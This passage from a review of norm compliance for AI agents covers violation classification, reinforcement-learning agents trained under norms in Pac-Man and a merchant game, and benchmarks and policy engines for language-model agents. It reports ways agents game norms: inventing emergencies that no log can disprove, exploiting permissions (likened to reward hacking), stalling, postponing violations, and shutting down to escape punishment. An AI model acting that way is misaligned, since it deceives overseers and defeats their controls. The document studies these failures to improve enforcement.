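| Trolling | The agent acts openly, gives no reasons and wants the sanction. | Apply the sanction and exclude the case from the review of norms. |

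Suppose a company requires its invoice agent to get approval before paying. If the agent secretly pays early to collect a discount, it commits a direct violation. If it pays a hospital's electricity bill without approval to prevent a power cut, and no emergency has been declared, its action may be a justified exception. If it openly pays small invoices without approval because it considers the rule wasteful, and accepts suspension, it commits civil disobedience. An agent that did not know about the rule has not disobeyed it, so it should receive a milder response, and the company should make the rule clearer.

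Their proposed system determines which norms the agent has violated, then classifies each violation and sends it to the appropriate procedure. The norms are separate from the policy on sanctions, so a waiver does not erase the violation. Unlike a payment under N3, the hospital payment therefore violates N1 and triggers N2 even if the company waives the sanction. This is sensible for an AI agent because people find out about the exceptions the agent makes.

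One weakness of the classification is that direct violation is the default for anything that fits no other type. An agent that pays without approval and promptly admits it, with no excuse or protest, is in the same class as one that hides the payment. The only difference is that the second agent also violates N2, the duty to notify. Another weakness is that the scheme depends heavily on the agent's own account. At a minimum, the institution accepts a justification if it is relevant, consistent with the recorded account and not contradicted by reliable evidence, so an agent could escape a sanction by inventing an emergency that no log can disprove.

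The proposal has not been implemented. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would not have taught them more about the proposal's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did, but a small experiment could at least have measured how often the classifier accepts a false justification. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave the question of how an agent might contest a decision to future work.

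## Can a learning agent be trained to follow explicit norms?

A company could also teach its invoice agent the norms in advance by making sanctions part of its training. A reinforcement-learning agent pursues reward, so it will follow N1 only if a violation loses it more reward than it gains, or if a program outside the agent removes the forbidden action. Emery Neufeld and colleagues at TU Wien, a university in Vienna, have tried both methods since 2021, using the merchant game and Pac-Man.

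Pac-Man moves through a maze eating pellets worth 10 points each, and earns another 500 points by eating them all. It loses if it runs into one of two ghosts. But for a short time after it eats a "power pellet", the ghosts are harmless and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating either ghost, while the "vegetarian" norm forbids eating only a particular one.

### Filtering actions one step at a time

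Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested a normative supervisor that they had introduced a year earlier. The supervisor leaves the trained agent as it is and intervenes at every step:

1. It translates the current state of the game into facts.
2. It gives these facts and the norms to a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic.
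3. It removes every action that the prover shows to be forbidden.
4. The agent takes the most rewarding action that remains.

If no action complies, the supervisor offers the agent the least bad actions, which are those with the highest score. An action's score is the number of norms that apply minus the number that the action would override.

The agent had trained on 250 games without any norms. Over 1,000 test games, it averaged 1.74 ghosts eaten per game without the supervisor and 0.043 with the supervisor enforcing the vegan norm. It won about 91% of its games either way, but its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210 because ghosts are worth points. The prover averaged 1.1 milliseconds per query, and choosing a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. Neufeld and colleagues also added a contrary-to-duty norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so standing still. With this norm added,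 the supervisor recommended only stopping in a recorded position where Pac-Man could not avoid a violation.

The remaining violations occur because the supervisor checks only the next move, so it cannot steer Pac-Man away from places where it could be trapped. Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man has no compliant action only when a ghost corners it in a dead end or it is trapped between two ghosts. Adding norms by hand can make matters worse. When the researchers also forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, it won only 13.9% of its games. One reason was that its training still favoured the forbidden direction and the next best action was sometimes to stop, so it stood still until a ghost caught it.

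### Counting violations during training

An agent can learn to look ahead if it encounters the norms during training. In an earlier method, the agent received a fixed penalty for any action that broke a norm, and it prioritised avoiding penalties over its task. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) shows why this method fails for contrary-to-duty norms. The pacifist merchant is already violating one norm when it is in a dangerous area. It ought to unload its goods, but fighting the bandits incurs the same penalty as unloading and is more profitable, so it fights.

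Neufeld's remedy is to count violations, where a violation is anything that the prover can show to be obligatory but cannot show to be the case. Fighting in a dangerous area then involves two violations and unloading only one. The agent first keeps the actions with the best long-term prospects of compliance, then narrows these to the ones with the fewest immediate violations, and finally picks the one that best serves its task. The merchant trained in this way unloaded its goods. On a map with four dangerous areas, it entered one that it could have avoided, because the detour would have forced it through two more.

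Neufeld proves that this policy minimises the expected number of non-compliant steps, with later steps counting for less. A step with five violations counts the same as a step with one, because the number of violations only breaks ties between actions that are equally good in the long run. An agent could therefore accept one step with five violations to avoid two steps with one violation each.

Calling a theorem prover throughout training is slow, so Neufeld also computed in advance a table of the number of violations for every combination of labels and actions. This took 484 milliseconds for the merchant and cut the time for 500 rounds of training from 733 milliseconds to 3. Including the preparation, the total time fell by about a third for 500 rounds and almost 90% for 3,000. But the table still doubles in size with each new label, and the logic cannot express deadlines.

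### Punishing violations instead of rewarding compliance

Temporal logic can express deadlines. A restraining bolt pairs temporal logic formulas with rewards. The original 2019 version rewards an agent for satisfying a formula. Neufeld and colleagues found in 2024 that this backfires with conditional norms, because an agent also satisfies "if *p*, then *q*" whenever *p* is false. The agent earns the reward at every step where it does nothing wrong, which gives it a reason to prolong the run.

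In one example, a merchant may not take wood from trees. It starts in a dangerous area. It can obey the norm and sell only ore, disobey and sell both wood and ore, or stall by trying to escape from bandits 15 times until the damage ends the run. The table gives the total value of each policy if rewards shrink by 10% per step. The last column applies the same figures to a punishment.

| Policy | Task alone | With reward *r* for each compliant step | With punishment *r* for the violation |
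|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 75.4 | 75.4 + 6.51*r* | 75.4 |
| Disobey | 143.0 | 143.0 + 5.86*r* | 143.0 − 0.66*r* |
| Stall | −10.3 | −10.3 + 7.94*r* | −10.3 |

No reward works, because the reward would have to be more than 103.1 for obeying to beat disobeying but less than 60.0 for obeying to beat stalling. With a punishment, stalling earns nothing extra, and any *r* above 103.1 is enough.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore replaced the compliance formulas with violation specifications, much as Anderson defined obligation by violation. Their normative restraining bolts cover three kinds of duty, where *p* triggers the duty, *q* is its content and *d* its deadline:

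| Duty | Violation specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | F(*p* ∧ ¬*q*) | Whenever the agent pays, it must record the payment at the same step. |
| Maintenance | F(*p* ∧ (¬*d* U ¬*q*)) | Once an invoice arrives, the agent must refrain from paying it until approval. |
| Achievement | F(*p* ∧ (¬*q* U *d*)) | After an unapproved payment, the agent must notify the officer before the deadline. |

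Under the formula for achievement, a notice given at the moment of the deadline counts as late. N2 allows three steps, so *d* must become true at the fourth step after the payment. The formula is also false if the run ends before *d* becomes true, so an agent that could shut itself down after an unapproved payment would escape the punishment for not giving notice.

The training program turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads the events of a run. N2's automaton is idle until there is an unapproved payment, then waits for a notice. It returns to idle if the notice arrives before the deadline; otherwise, the agent receives the punishment. The agent can observe the states of the game and of each automaton, so it can learn that failing to send a notice when one is due leads to punishment.

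The automaton restarts after each punishment so that it can detect another violation. For a maintenance duty, it goes back only one state, so that every further step of violation adds to the penalty. But restarting creates a problem when duties overlap. If the agent makes a second unapproved payment while the first notice is still due, the automaton restarts at the first deadline and stops tracking the second payment. A company would need one automaton for each invoice, much as a monitor needs a separate instance of the norm.

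Punishment does not always prevent stalling. If every route to the goal involves a violation, doing nothing may again be the best policy. When Neufeld and colleagues tested the pacifist norms, they set up the game so that the merchant had to keep moving towards the market.

### Exceptions that an agent can exploit

A permission works as a reward that cancels a punishment. For N3, the agent would lose *r* for any unapproved payment and get *r* back if there was an emergency. The reward cancels the punishment but does not stop other norms from being triggered, so the formula for N2 must still include emergencies explicitly.

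Permissions can also encourage a learning agent to violate a norm. In one of the 2022 experiments, Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once it had eaten one in violation of the ban. Over 1,000 games, it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the vegan norm alone. They attribute the increase to the extra reward, which they say led the agent to learn to get into more situations where eating a ghost was unavoidable.

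*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls a related problem "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way its designers did not intend. Its tests include cases where the agent itself creates the condition that defeats a norm. An invoice agent able to declare emergencies could do the same with N3, without violating N1.

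### Computing punishments from priorities

The merchant's punishments in 2024 came from trial and error. In the ordered version of 2025, Neufeld and colleagues treat each norm as a separate objective, with a score of −1 per violation, and ask the designer only to rank the norms. The program then computes the punishments:

1. It finds all the policies that would be best under some set of punishments.
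2. Among these, it selects the policy that does best on the most important norm, breaking ties by the next norm, and so on.
3. It finds the smallest punishments under which the selected policy beats all the others.

If every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms, some policy minimises the violations of every norm at once. If the norms conflict, such a policy may not exist, but there is always a policy that minimises violations in order of the norms' priority. Any policy that is optimal under the computed punishments minimises violations in this order.

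The policies in the theorem minimise the expected discounted number of violations. If each step reduces a violation's weight by 10%, a violation ten steps away has a weight of only 0.35, so two of those weigh less than one violation now. An agent can therefore be "maximally compliant" by postponing its violations. The theorem is also about optimal policies, and an agent that is still learning may fall short of them. The method for finding the candidate policies is a form of value iteration, so the designer has to know the probabilities of moving between states, even though the agent does not.

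In one test, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, less importantly, avoid danger. With only the norm against danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the other. The computed punishments were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering danger. The less important norm has the larger punishment, presumably because breaking it is more profitable. It would therefore be hard to guess these numbers from the ranking alone.

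Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, a designer can also suspend a norm without retraining. When a permission to take wood began only at step 15, the merchant passed the first tree and took wood from the second. However, the method requires a lot of computation. Even for a game on a small map, computing the two punishments for the sunset test took about two and a half hours on a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

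### Pac-Man with neural networks

Apart from the supervisor, the methods so far store a value for every combination of state and action, which is impossible in most realistic settings. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined restraining bolts with two standard methods for training neural networks: DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. They used a smaller maze with 55 pellets and a maximum score of 1,795, and added two norms. The "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which conflicts with the "vegan" norm. The "penalty" norm requires it to give up a turn after eating a ghost.

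The table gives results for the training method chosen for each set of norms. Each row is an average over 20 trained agents that played 10,000 games each.

| Norms | Method | Violations per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | (ate 3.71 ghosts, failed "hungry" in 65% of games) | 84% | 1,490 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
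| Hungry | PPO | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | hungry 0.036, vegan 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | hungry 0.033, vegan 1.10, penalty 0.003 | 90% | 1,030 |

The last two rows are the most impressive. An agent that obeys the hungry norm has to eat one ghost, so 1.03 vegan violations per game is close to the minimum. With the penalty norm, the agent nearly always gave up its turn after a violation, so it had learned a contrary-to-duty obligation. But the results depend heavily on the training method. Under the hungry and vegan norms, an agent trained with DQN won only 18% of its games and violated the hungry norm in 41%.

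Learning from images of the screen was harder. Agents learned the vegan and hungry norms, but they broke the vegetarian norm more often because the two ghosts look similar when Pac-Man can eat them. Training did not produce good policies for combinations of norms that conflict. The punishment for not eating a ghost comes long after the missed opportunity, so the agent struggles to connect the two.

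### Why strict priority fails

Neufeld and colleagues could not feasibly compute exact punishments for Pac-Man, and they no longer wanted a strict order of norms anyway. In their example, a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Under a strict order, the car would never leave the garage, because any trip carries some risk of collision.

They instead tried 100 combinations of punishments for each set of norms and chose the one whose agents had the best overall score:

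score = (game points ÷ maximum points) + the sum over all norms of *b*ᵏ × (share of possible violations avoided)

Here *k* is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms, and *b* determines how much each rank matters. A very large *b* restores the strict order. In the car example, suppose there is one norm of rank 1 and a successful trip is worth 1 point. The formula then favours leaving the garage if the probability of a collision is below 1/*b*. At *b* = 10, the value used for Pac-Man, the car would accept a risk of almost 10%. Choosing *b* is therefore as much a moral decision as a technical one, and a value that suits a game could permit reckless behaviour elsewhere.

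The garage is a thought experiment, but Pac-Man provides some evidence of the same effect. Under the hungry and vegetarian norms, raising *b* only slightly reduced violations of the more important hungry norm but considerably increased violations of the vegetarian norm.

A full search takes around 2,500 core-hours if each agent trains for 20 million steps, because training one agent takes about five hours on a single processor core and each combination requires five agents. The search also has no guarantee like the 2025 theorem, because it samples only some of the possible punishments.

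### Repairing a policy with answer sets

Answer set programming can correct an agent that has already learned to play. Hatschka and colleagues used it to forbid any move, including stopping, that could lead to Pac-Man eating a protected ghost. Like the supervisor, their filter checks one move at a time, and Pac-Man can still eat a ghost. Adam and Eiter's 2025 "policy fixes" method plans further ahead, searching for the smallest change to the agent's decisions that would make it comply. A later system, OFTEN-DEEPRL, builds such fixes into a neural-network policy. Neufeld and colleagues compared their agents with published results for both methods.

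| Method | Vegan: violations | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts, PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
| Restraining bolts, DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

Restraining bolts are clearly better for the vegan norm. The result is less clear for the vegetarian norm, where PPO had fewer violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL but a lower score, while DQN had more violations but a higher score. The restraining bolts also used more training games. Their main advantage is generality, since both repair methods need a hand-written model of the game and handle only maintenance obligations. The repair methods could not have represented the hungry norm or its conflict with the vegan norm.

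### Legal reasoning during planning

An agent that plans can check an action against the norms before taking it, without learning any punishments. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The central cell is forbidden unless the cube first visits a checkpoint. The robot's only inputs are a camera image and the position of its arm. A neural network called a world model predicts where each push would leave the cube, and a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic determines which cells are forbidden. The planner then discards pushes that are predicted to move the cube into a forbidden cell.

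Over 400 runs, the cube stayed entirely within legal cells 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as without legal reasoning. It reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with nearly all runs when the robot ignored the law. Legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per action. Waldner and colleagues could also change the law during a run. In 152 runs, the cube was in the centre when they revoked permission to be there, and in 114 of these the robot had moved it to a legal cell by the next step.

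Most violations came from perception errors. When the robot received the cube's true position from the simulator, compliance rose to 93%. The average error in the estimated position was 3.1 centimetres, almost a quarter of a cell's width, which is enough to turn a push that looks legal into a violation. Treating the cube as 4 centimetres larger on each side raised compliance to 88.7%.

The errors also led the reasoner to derive duties that did not apply. Under one norm, a robot whose cube was in the forbidden cell had to move it out. The reasoner derived this duty 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else, and the reasoner had drawn a valid conclusion from false facts.

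Even with perfect perception, someone has to decide what "in the cell" means. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under different readings of the ban. The robot complied in 97.8% of runs when the ban applied only to the centre of the cube at rest, but in 65.5% when it applied to any part of the cube at any point along its path.

### What if the labels are wrong?

The experiments with Pac-Man and the merchant avoid these problems because the game supplies the facts the norms refer to, such as which ghost Pac-Man has eaten. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that correct labels are a strong assumption for many real problems. They warn that wrong labels lead to missed or undeserved punishments, which slow learning and produce worse policies.

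For the invoice agent, the labels would include "approved" and "emergency", and a program might have to infer them from emails. Missed violations weaken a punishment just as they weaken a sanction, but false alarms may be worse, because most payments are proper. Suppose there are 500 proper payments for every forbidden one, and the program wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. Even if it catches every forbidden payment, five out of six punishments will be for proper payments, and the agent may learn to stop paying invoices altogether.

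Some labels also depend on constitutive norms such as N5, which adds up the payments on an invoice. The supervisor's theorem prover can apply such a norm itself, but restraining bolts rely on labels that already reflect it. If the labels leave it out, the agent will learn that splitting an invoice carries no penalty.

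## Should a language model apply its own obligations, or should a separate engine?

A language model can work from norms written in plain English. A company can put N1 to N6 into its agent's instructions, and the model can judge whether an email contains an approval without anyone defining a label first. In *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*, Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) proposed using language models to build normative agents. They wrote that traditional agents rely on brittle symbolic reasoning and are often given their norms in advance, which is unrealistic in open systems where norms change. In their example, a child under three asks a care robot for a large pair of scissors. The robot consults a language model, which identifies two norms that fetching them would violate and suggests asking the mother about safety scissors instead.

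The other option is a policy engine, a program outside the model that checks each requested action against written rules. The choice depends partly on how well models reason about norms and partly on what an engine can do when the model fails to meet an obligation.

### Applying written rules to a case

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems from US federal tax law, airline baggage rules, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each problem includes the relevant rules and the facts of a case, so the model needs no prior knowledge of the law. The model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, and a separate interpreter then computes the answer.

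The table shows the best score among eight general-purpose models on the hard subsets, which contain 28 to 80 problems each. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The others show macro-F1 scores out of 100, which weight both possible answers equally.

| Problems | Best direct answers | Best Prolog programs |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 44.4 (o3) |
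| Baggage fees | 37.8 (o3) | 90.8 (o3) |
| Tax, true or false | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

The best housing score is roughly what random guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions, which is about 50 if both answers are equally common. Dou and colleagues chose these problems for their difficulty, so the low scores are less surprising.

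Writing a program clearly helped only with baggage fees and housing law. For the amount of tax owed, the difference was much smaller than the margin of error of about 16 points either way. Even the result for baggage fees depended on the prompt, since o3 scored 90.8% with worked examples of Prolog programs but only 18.5% without them, which is worse than its direct answers. The examples probably mattered as much as the programming language.

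The errors explain why an interpreter doesn't help more. Dou and colleagues examined the problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. For the amount of tax owed, the most common error was encoding the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. An interpreter draws valid conclusions from a program even when the program's rules or facts are wrong, much as the legal reasoner for the robot arm derived duties from false positions of the cube. One advantage of programs is that a faulty one often fails to run, which somebody can notice, whereas models that answered directly were more likely to give a wrong answer with no sign of the error.

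Dou and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, extra training on the other problems. Its score for baggage fees rose from 15.9% to as much as 60.4%, but its score for the amount of tax owed never reached 10%.

### Looking up the rules

Most of a long statute is irrelevant to any one case, so a model might do better by searching the text than by receiving all of it at once. Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *DAR*, put the rules in a file and gave nine models a harness (software that lets a model use tools) so that they could search the file, read parts of it and run calculations. The table shows the percentage of the hard tax problems that six of the models answered correctly with a harness named Terminus-KIRA.

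| Model | Direct answers | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34 | 11 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that a harness helps frontier models and hurts open-source ones. Their tax figures don't quite support this, because Qwen3.5-397B is open-source and had the highest score. The harness did hurt the smaller Qwen3.5 models, so capability seems to matter more than whether a model is open-source. The choice of harness matters too, since Qwen3.5-397B fell to 29% with a different harness, Terminus-2. For baggage fees, every open-source model dropped almost to zero, while GPT-5.2 rose from 2% to 36%.

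A ten-minute time limit may explain part of the loss. Dou and colleagues counted any longer attempt as wrong, and some models used far more text with a harness. Qwen3.5-122B averaged about 401,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem with one, compared with about 18,000 when it answered directly.

Scores like these depend on the set-up as well as the model. Without tools or Prolog, GPT-5.1 answered 16% of the hard tax problems correctly in *DeonticBench* and 54% in *DAR*. For baggage fees, it scored 28% and 86%. The prompts or settings presumably differed. Apart from the Qwen3.5 family, the models in both studies date from 2025, and *DAR* ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to "none". Current models with full reasoning would probably do considerably better.

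### Inferences about duty and permission

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested single steps of reasoning, comparing inferences about duties and permissions with similar ones about what is certain or possible. The models tested were from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Llama 3. Without worked examples, GPT-4o judged 84% of the basic deontic inferences correctly, compared with 94% of those about certainty and possibility. On syllogisms, which have two premises, it judged 78% of the deontic ones correctly and 63% of the others.

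Some of the test items come from the paradoxes of standard deontic logic (SDL), including Ross's paradox, which produced the odd duty to notify the officer or delete the ledger. SDL accepts these inferences, but Ozeki and colleagues counted rejecting them as correct. GPT-4o rejected them 40% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B only 10%. Both models rejected all of them once the prompt included an example of each pattern, but Ozeki and colleagues suspect that the models may just have copied the pattern.

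Like people, the models also tended to accept free choice, the inference from "you may do A or B" to "you may do A". But they often accepted the inference from "you may do A" to "you may do A or B" too. Combining these steps is dangerous because an agent could go from "I may pay by card" to "I may pay by card or delete the ledger", and then to "I may delete the ledger". The test presented each step separately, so it doesn't show whether a model would combine them.

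GPT-4o accepted only 57% of inferences from an obligation to a permission but every inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", even though the two forms of inference are logically equivalent. The test's wording partly explains this apparent inconsistency. Some of the permissions used the words "can choose to", and it is reasonable to deny that "you must take care of your health" implies "you can choose to take care of your health", because a duty leaves no choice.

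Newer models do much better on a related task. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. The rule might be that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. Each of four cards shows one half of a case: blood, no blood, gloves or no gloves. The model has to choose the cards that could reveal a violation, which are "blood" and "no gloves". Without worked examples, the reasoning models gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B solved 97.5% to 100% of these puzzles. All nine models did better with duties than with arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. Simple conditional duties are therefore no longer much of an obstacle, at least for models trained to reason.

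None of the patterns in these two tests is a contrary-to-duty problem, and *DeonticBench* has no category for such problems. So the results do not show whether a model that has broken N1 would recognise its duty under N2.

### The word "must"

A model first has to recognise whether a sentence states a duty. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave models everyday statements that express no obligation. GPT-4o classified 2% of them as obligations, but 98% after the researchers added words such as "must" or "should". On a scale from 0 to 5, adding such words raised its average rating from 0.1 to 4.9, while people's ratings rose from 1.9 to 3.3.

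The basic prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", which is arguably true of any sentence that contains "must". But the effect remained when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence was an obligation or required compliance in all cases. Combining examples with explicit reasoning reduced the effect.

The opposite error, missing a duty, may matter more for an agent. GPT-4o recognised only 6% of the duties in a dataset when they were stated without such words. Company manuals often state duties this way, as in "payments over €1,000 go through the finance officer". A model that reads this sentence as a description could miss N1.

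These models also date from 2024, but newer ones give a further reason for caution. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that language models use words of obligation much less than people do. In one comparison of creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them 9.7 times per 10,000 words and people 25.7 times. A model that summarises a policy for another model could therefore drop the words that mark some duties as duties, though neither study tests this.

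### Knowing a rule and obeying it

An agent can understand a prohibition and still break it during a long task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 business tasks with explicit prohibitions, such as a ban on changing a particular record. Across sixteen runs, agents respected all the relevant prohibitions in 84.8% to 95.2% of these tasks, so even the most compliant agent broke a rule in about one task in twenty. That agent ranked only fourteenth overall, and an agent that attempts less has fewer chances to break a rule.

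Compliance can also decline during a conversation. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following instructions to act. The pattern is less general than the title suggests. Qwen 3.5 397B's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, but its compliance with the other four prohibitions never fell below 90%.

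*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes agents that do what the user asked but break a policy because their context lacks a relevant fact. For example, an invoice agent may accept an approval from a manager who lost the authority to give it yesterday. A model that reasons better would make the same mistake, but an engine connected to the staff directory would reject the approval.

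### Moving the norms outside the model

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes AgenticRei, a design that keeps the norms entirely outside the language model. Its policy language builds on the Rei framework and uses OWL, a web standard for describing classes of things and the relations between them. The system intercepts every tool call and every message between agents, and passes both through the same policy engine, audit log and obligation manager.

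Besides permissions and prohibitions, the policies can contain duties that arise after an action, such as notifying the head of security. They can also contain dispensations, which waive a duty in particular circumstances, and rules for deciding which policy prevails in a conflict.

If AgenticRei blocked every payment that violated N1, N2 would never apply. Suppose instead that the company only records such payments for now, as it might while testing new rules. A system of this design would then handle the invoice agent roughly as follows:

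1. The agent calls the payment tool. The engine finds no approval and no emergency, so the payment violates N1. The audit log records the violation and the payment goes through.
2. The obligation manager opens a duty to notify the finance officer by step 3. This is an instance of N2, like those in the monitoring systems described earlier.
3. At step 1 the agent sends the officer a message. The system intercepts it, matches it with the open duty and marks the duty as fulfilled.
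4. If no notice has passed through the system by the end of step 3, the obligation manager marks the duty as violated.

The system covers messages as well as tool calls, which helps because a notice is a message. A monitor that tracked only the payment tool would record the duty to give notice but could not detect when it was fulfilled.

Unlike the permission in N3, a dispensation would not prevent a violation of N1. For example, if the officer was watching when the agent made a forbidden payment, the company might waive the notice required by N2, but the violation of N1 would stay on record.

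Class hierarchies reduce the number of rules an author has to write. If an OWL ontology defines an instant transfer as a kind of payment, N1 covers instant transfers without another rule. This definition resembles a constitutive norm, but N5 requires adding up two payments on the same invoice, which a hierarchy alone cannot do.

### What XACML, Rego and Cedar can express

The proposal says that three existing policy languages, XACML, Rego and Cedar, address only permissions and prohibitions. This is accurate for Cedar. An application asks whether someone may do something, and Cedar answers "allow" or "deny". N1 and N3 would become a single policy:

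```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
unless { context.approved || context.emergency };
```

According to Cedar's documentation, a `forbid` policy always overrides a `permit` policy. N3 therefore cannot be a separate permission that overrides N1, and its condition has to be written into the ban, as in LTL. Cedar also denies any request that no policy permits, so the company would need a `permit` policy for ordinary payments. A policy can include an annotation, such as a reminder to notify the officer, but annotations do not affect the decision. Another program would have to read the annotation and act on it.

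Rego is more flexible. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* presents it as a language for queries about structured data, including whether the data violate the expected state of a system. Decisions are not limited to allow or deny, as Open Policy Agent's general documentation points out, and a policy can return any structured data. For an emergency payment that the company wants to hear about, it could return this:

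```
{"allow": true, "duties": [{"notify": "finance officer", "within_steps": 3}]}
```

But "duties" has no special meaning in Rego. The program that requested the decision has to store the duty, watch for a notice and track the deadline. It could also send the agent's log to a Rego policy at each step and query which duties are overdue. Rego can therefore express the test for a violation of N2, if other software keeps the log and runs the query.

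In XACML, an OASIS standard, a decision point evaluates the policies and an enforcement point carries out the decision. The `<Obligations>` element contains actions that the enforcement point must perform along with the decision. If the enforcement point can't interpret or fulfil an obligation, it must deny access. It can safely ignore advice, which has a separate element. The draft of version 4.0 merges the two into a single "notice" element, with an attribute that indicates whether the notice is an obligation.

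With XACML 3.0, the company could permit emergency payments on condition that the enforcement point emails the finance officer. Unlike the duty in N2, this one belongs to the enforcement software rather than the agent, accompanies a decision about a request rather than depending on a violation, and does not persist afterwards. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 discussion on the OASIS mailing list, one participant explained that the decision point cannot detect that the enforcement point was unable to comply.

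The standard doesn't define any particular obligations either, so whoever writes a policy and whoever operates the enforcement point have to agree on what each one means. Another message on the OASIS mailing list gives the example of a duty to send an email. Fulfilling it could mean queuing the email, sending it, or receiving a digitally signed acknowledgement from the recipient. N2 has the same ambiguity, and a deontic policy language would not remove it.

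XACML provides several combining algorithms for resolving conflicts between policies, and policy writers can define their own. The proposal's further claim that all three languages lack a way to resolve such conflicts is therefore too strong for XACML. Under "deny-overrides", a single refusal determines the outcome. Under "first-applicable", the first rule whose conditions are met determines it, so a policy writer can let N3 prevail over N1 by listing N3 first.

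| | Duties | Who tracks a duty after the decision? | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | none | other software | a ban always prevails |
| Rego | only as data that a policy returns | other software | the author writes the rule |
| XACML 3.0 | for the enforcement point, along with a decision | other software | the author chooses an algorithm |
| AgenticRei | for the agent, after an action | the obligation manager | the author writes a rule about policies |

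AgenticRei's main addition is therefore the obligation manager. A company that already uses Rego or XACML could add a similar component without replacing its policy language, but would have to design the waivers and deadline handling itself.

### Measured effects of engines

The case for AgenticRei rests on worked examples, but researchers have measured simpler engines. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested an engine named FORGE on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. All the agents had the policy in their instructions, and FORGE also checked some agents' actions. When an agent tried to break an enforced rule, FORGE improved compliance without reducing task success. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds as measured at the agent, and the average cost of the model calls changed by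 less than 4%.

An engine can also help an agent complete its tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small Python checks that block a tool call if it would violate a policy. Some of the blocked calls would have silently put the database into a wrong state and made the task impossible to complete.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), however, found no significant effect from its own checks on τ²-bench. These results are compatible, because a check can change the outcome only if the agent attempts something forbidden. In the FORGE experiment, the engine blocked nothing in 117 of the airline comparisons and 270 of the shop comparisons. As models get better at following instructions, the average benefit of an engine should shrink. A company may still want one for payments, where a single violation can cost more than running all the checks.

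### Duties that the agent omits

These engines mostly block actions, but agents fail more often by omitting required ones. *MANTRA* (2026) tested six models in six domains and classified their failures automatically. In 58% of the failures, the agent never made a required tool call, and in 20% it made a forbidden one, which an engine could have blocked.

A gate can enforce some required calls indirectly. Many of the omissions in *MANTRA* came from agents that changed data without reading it first, and a gate can refuse the change until the agent has read the data. N1 has this form because approval must come before payment, but N2 requires a notice after payment. A gate could block further payments until the agent sends the notice, but this doesn't work if the agent has no more invoices to pay.

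If the software sent the notice itself, as with an obligation in XACML, the notice would contain only what the software has on record, such as the amount and the time, and not the agent's reason for paying.

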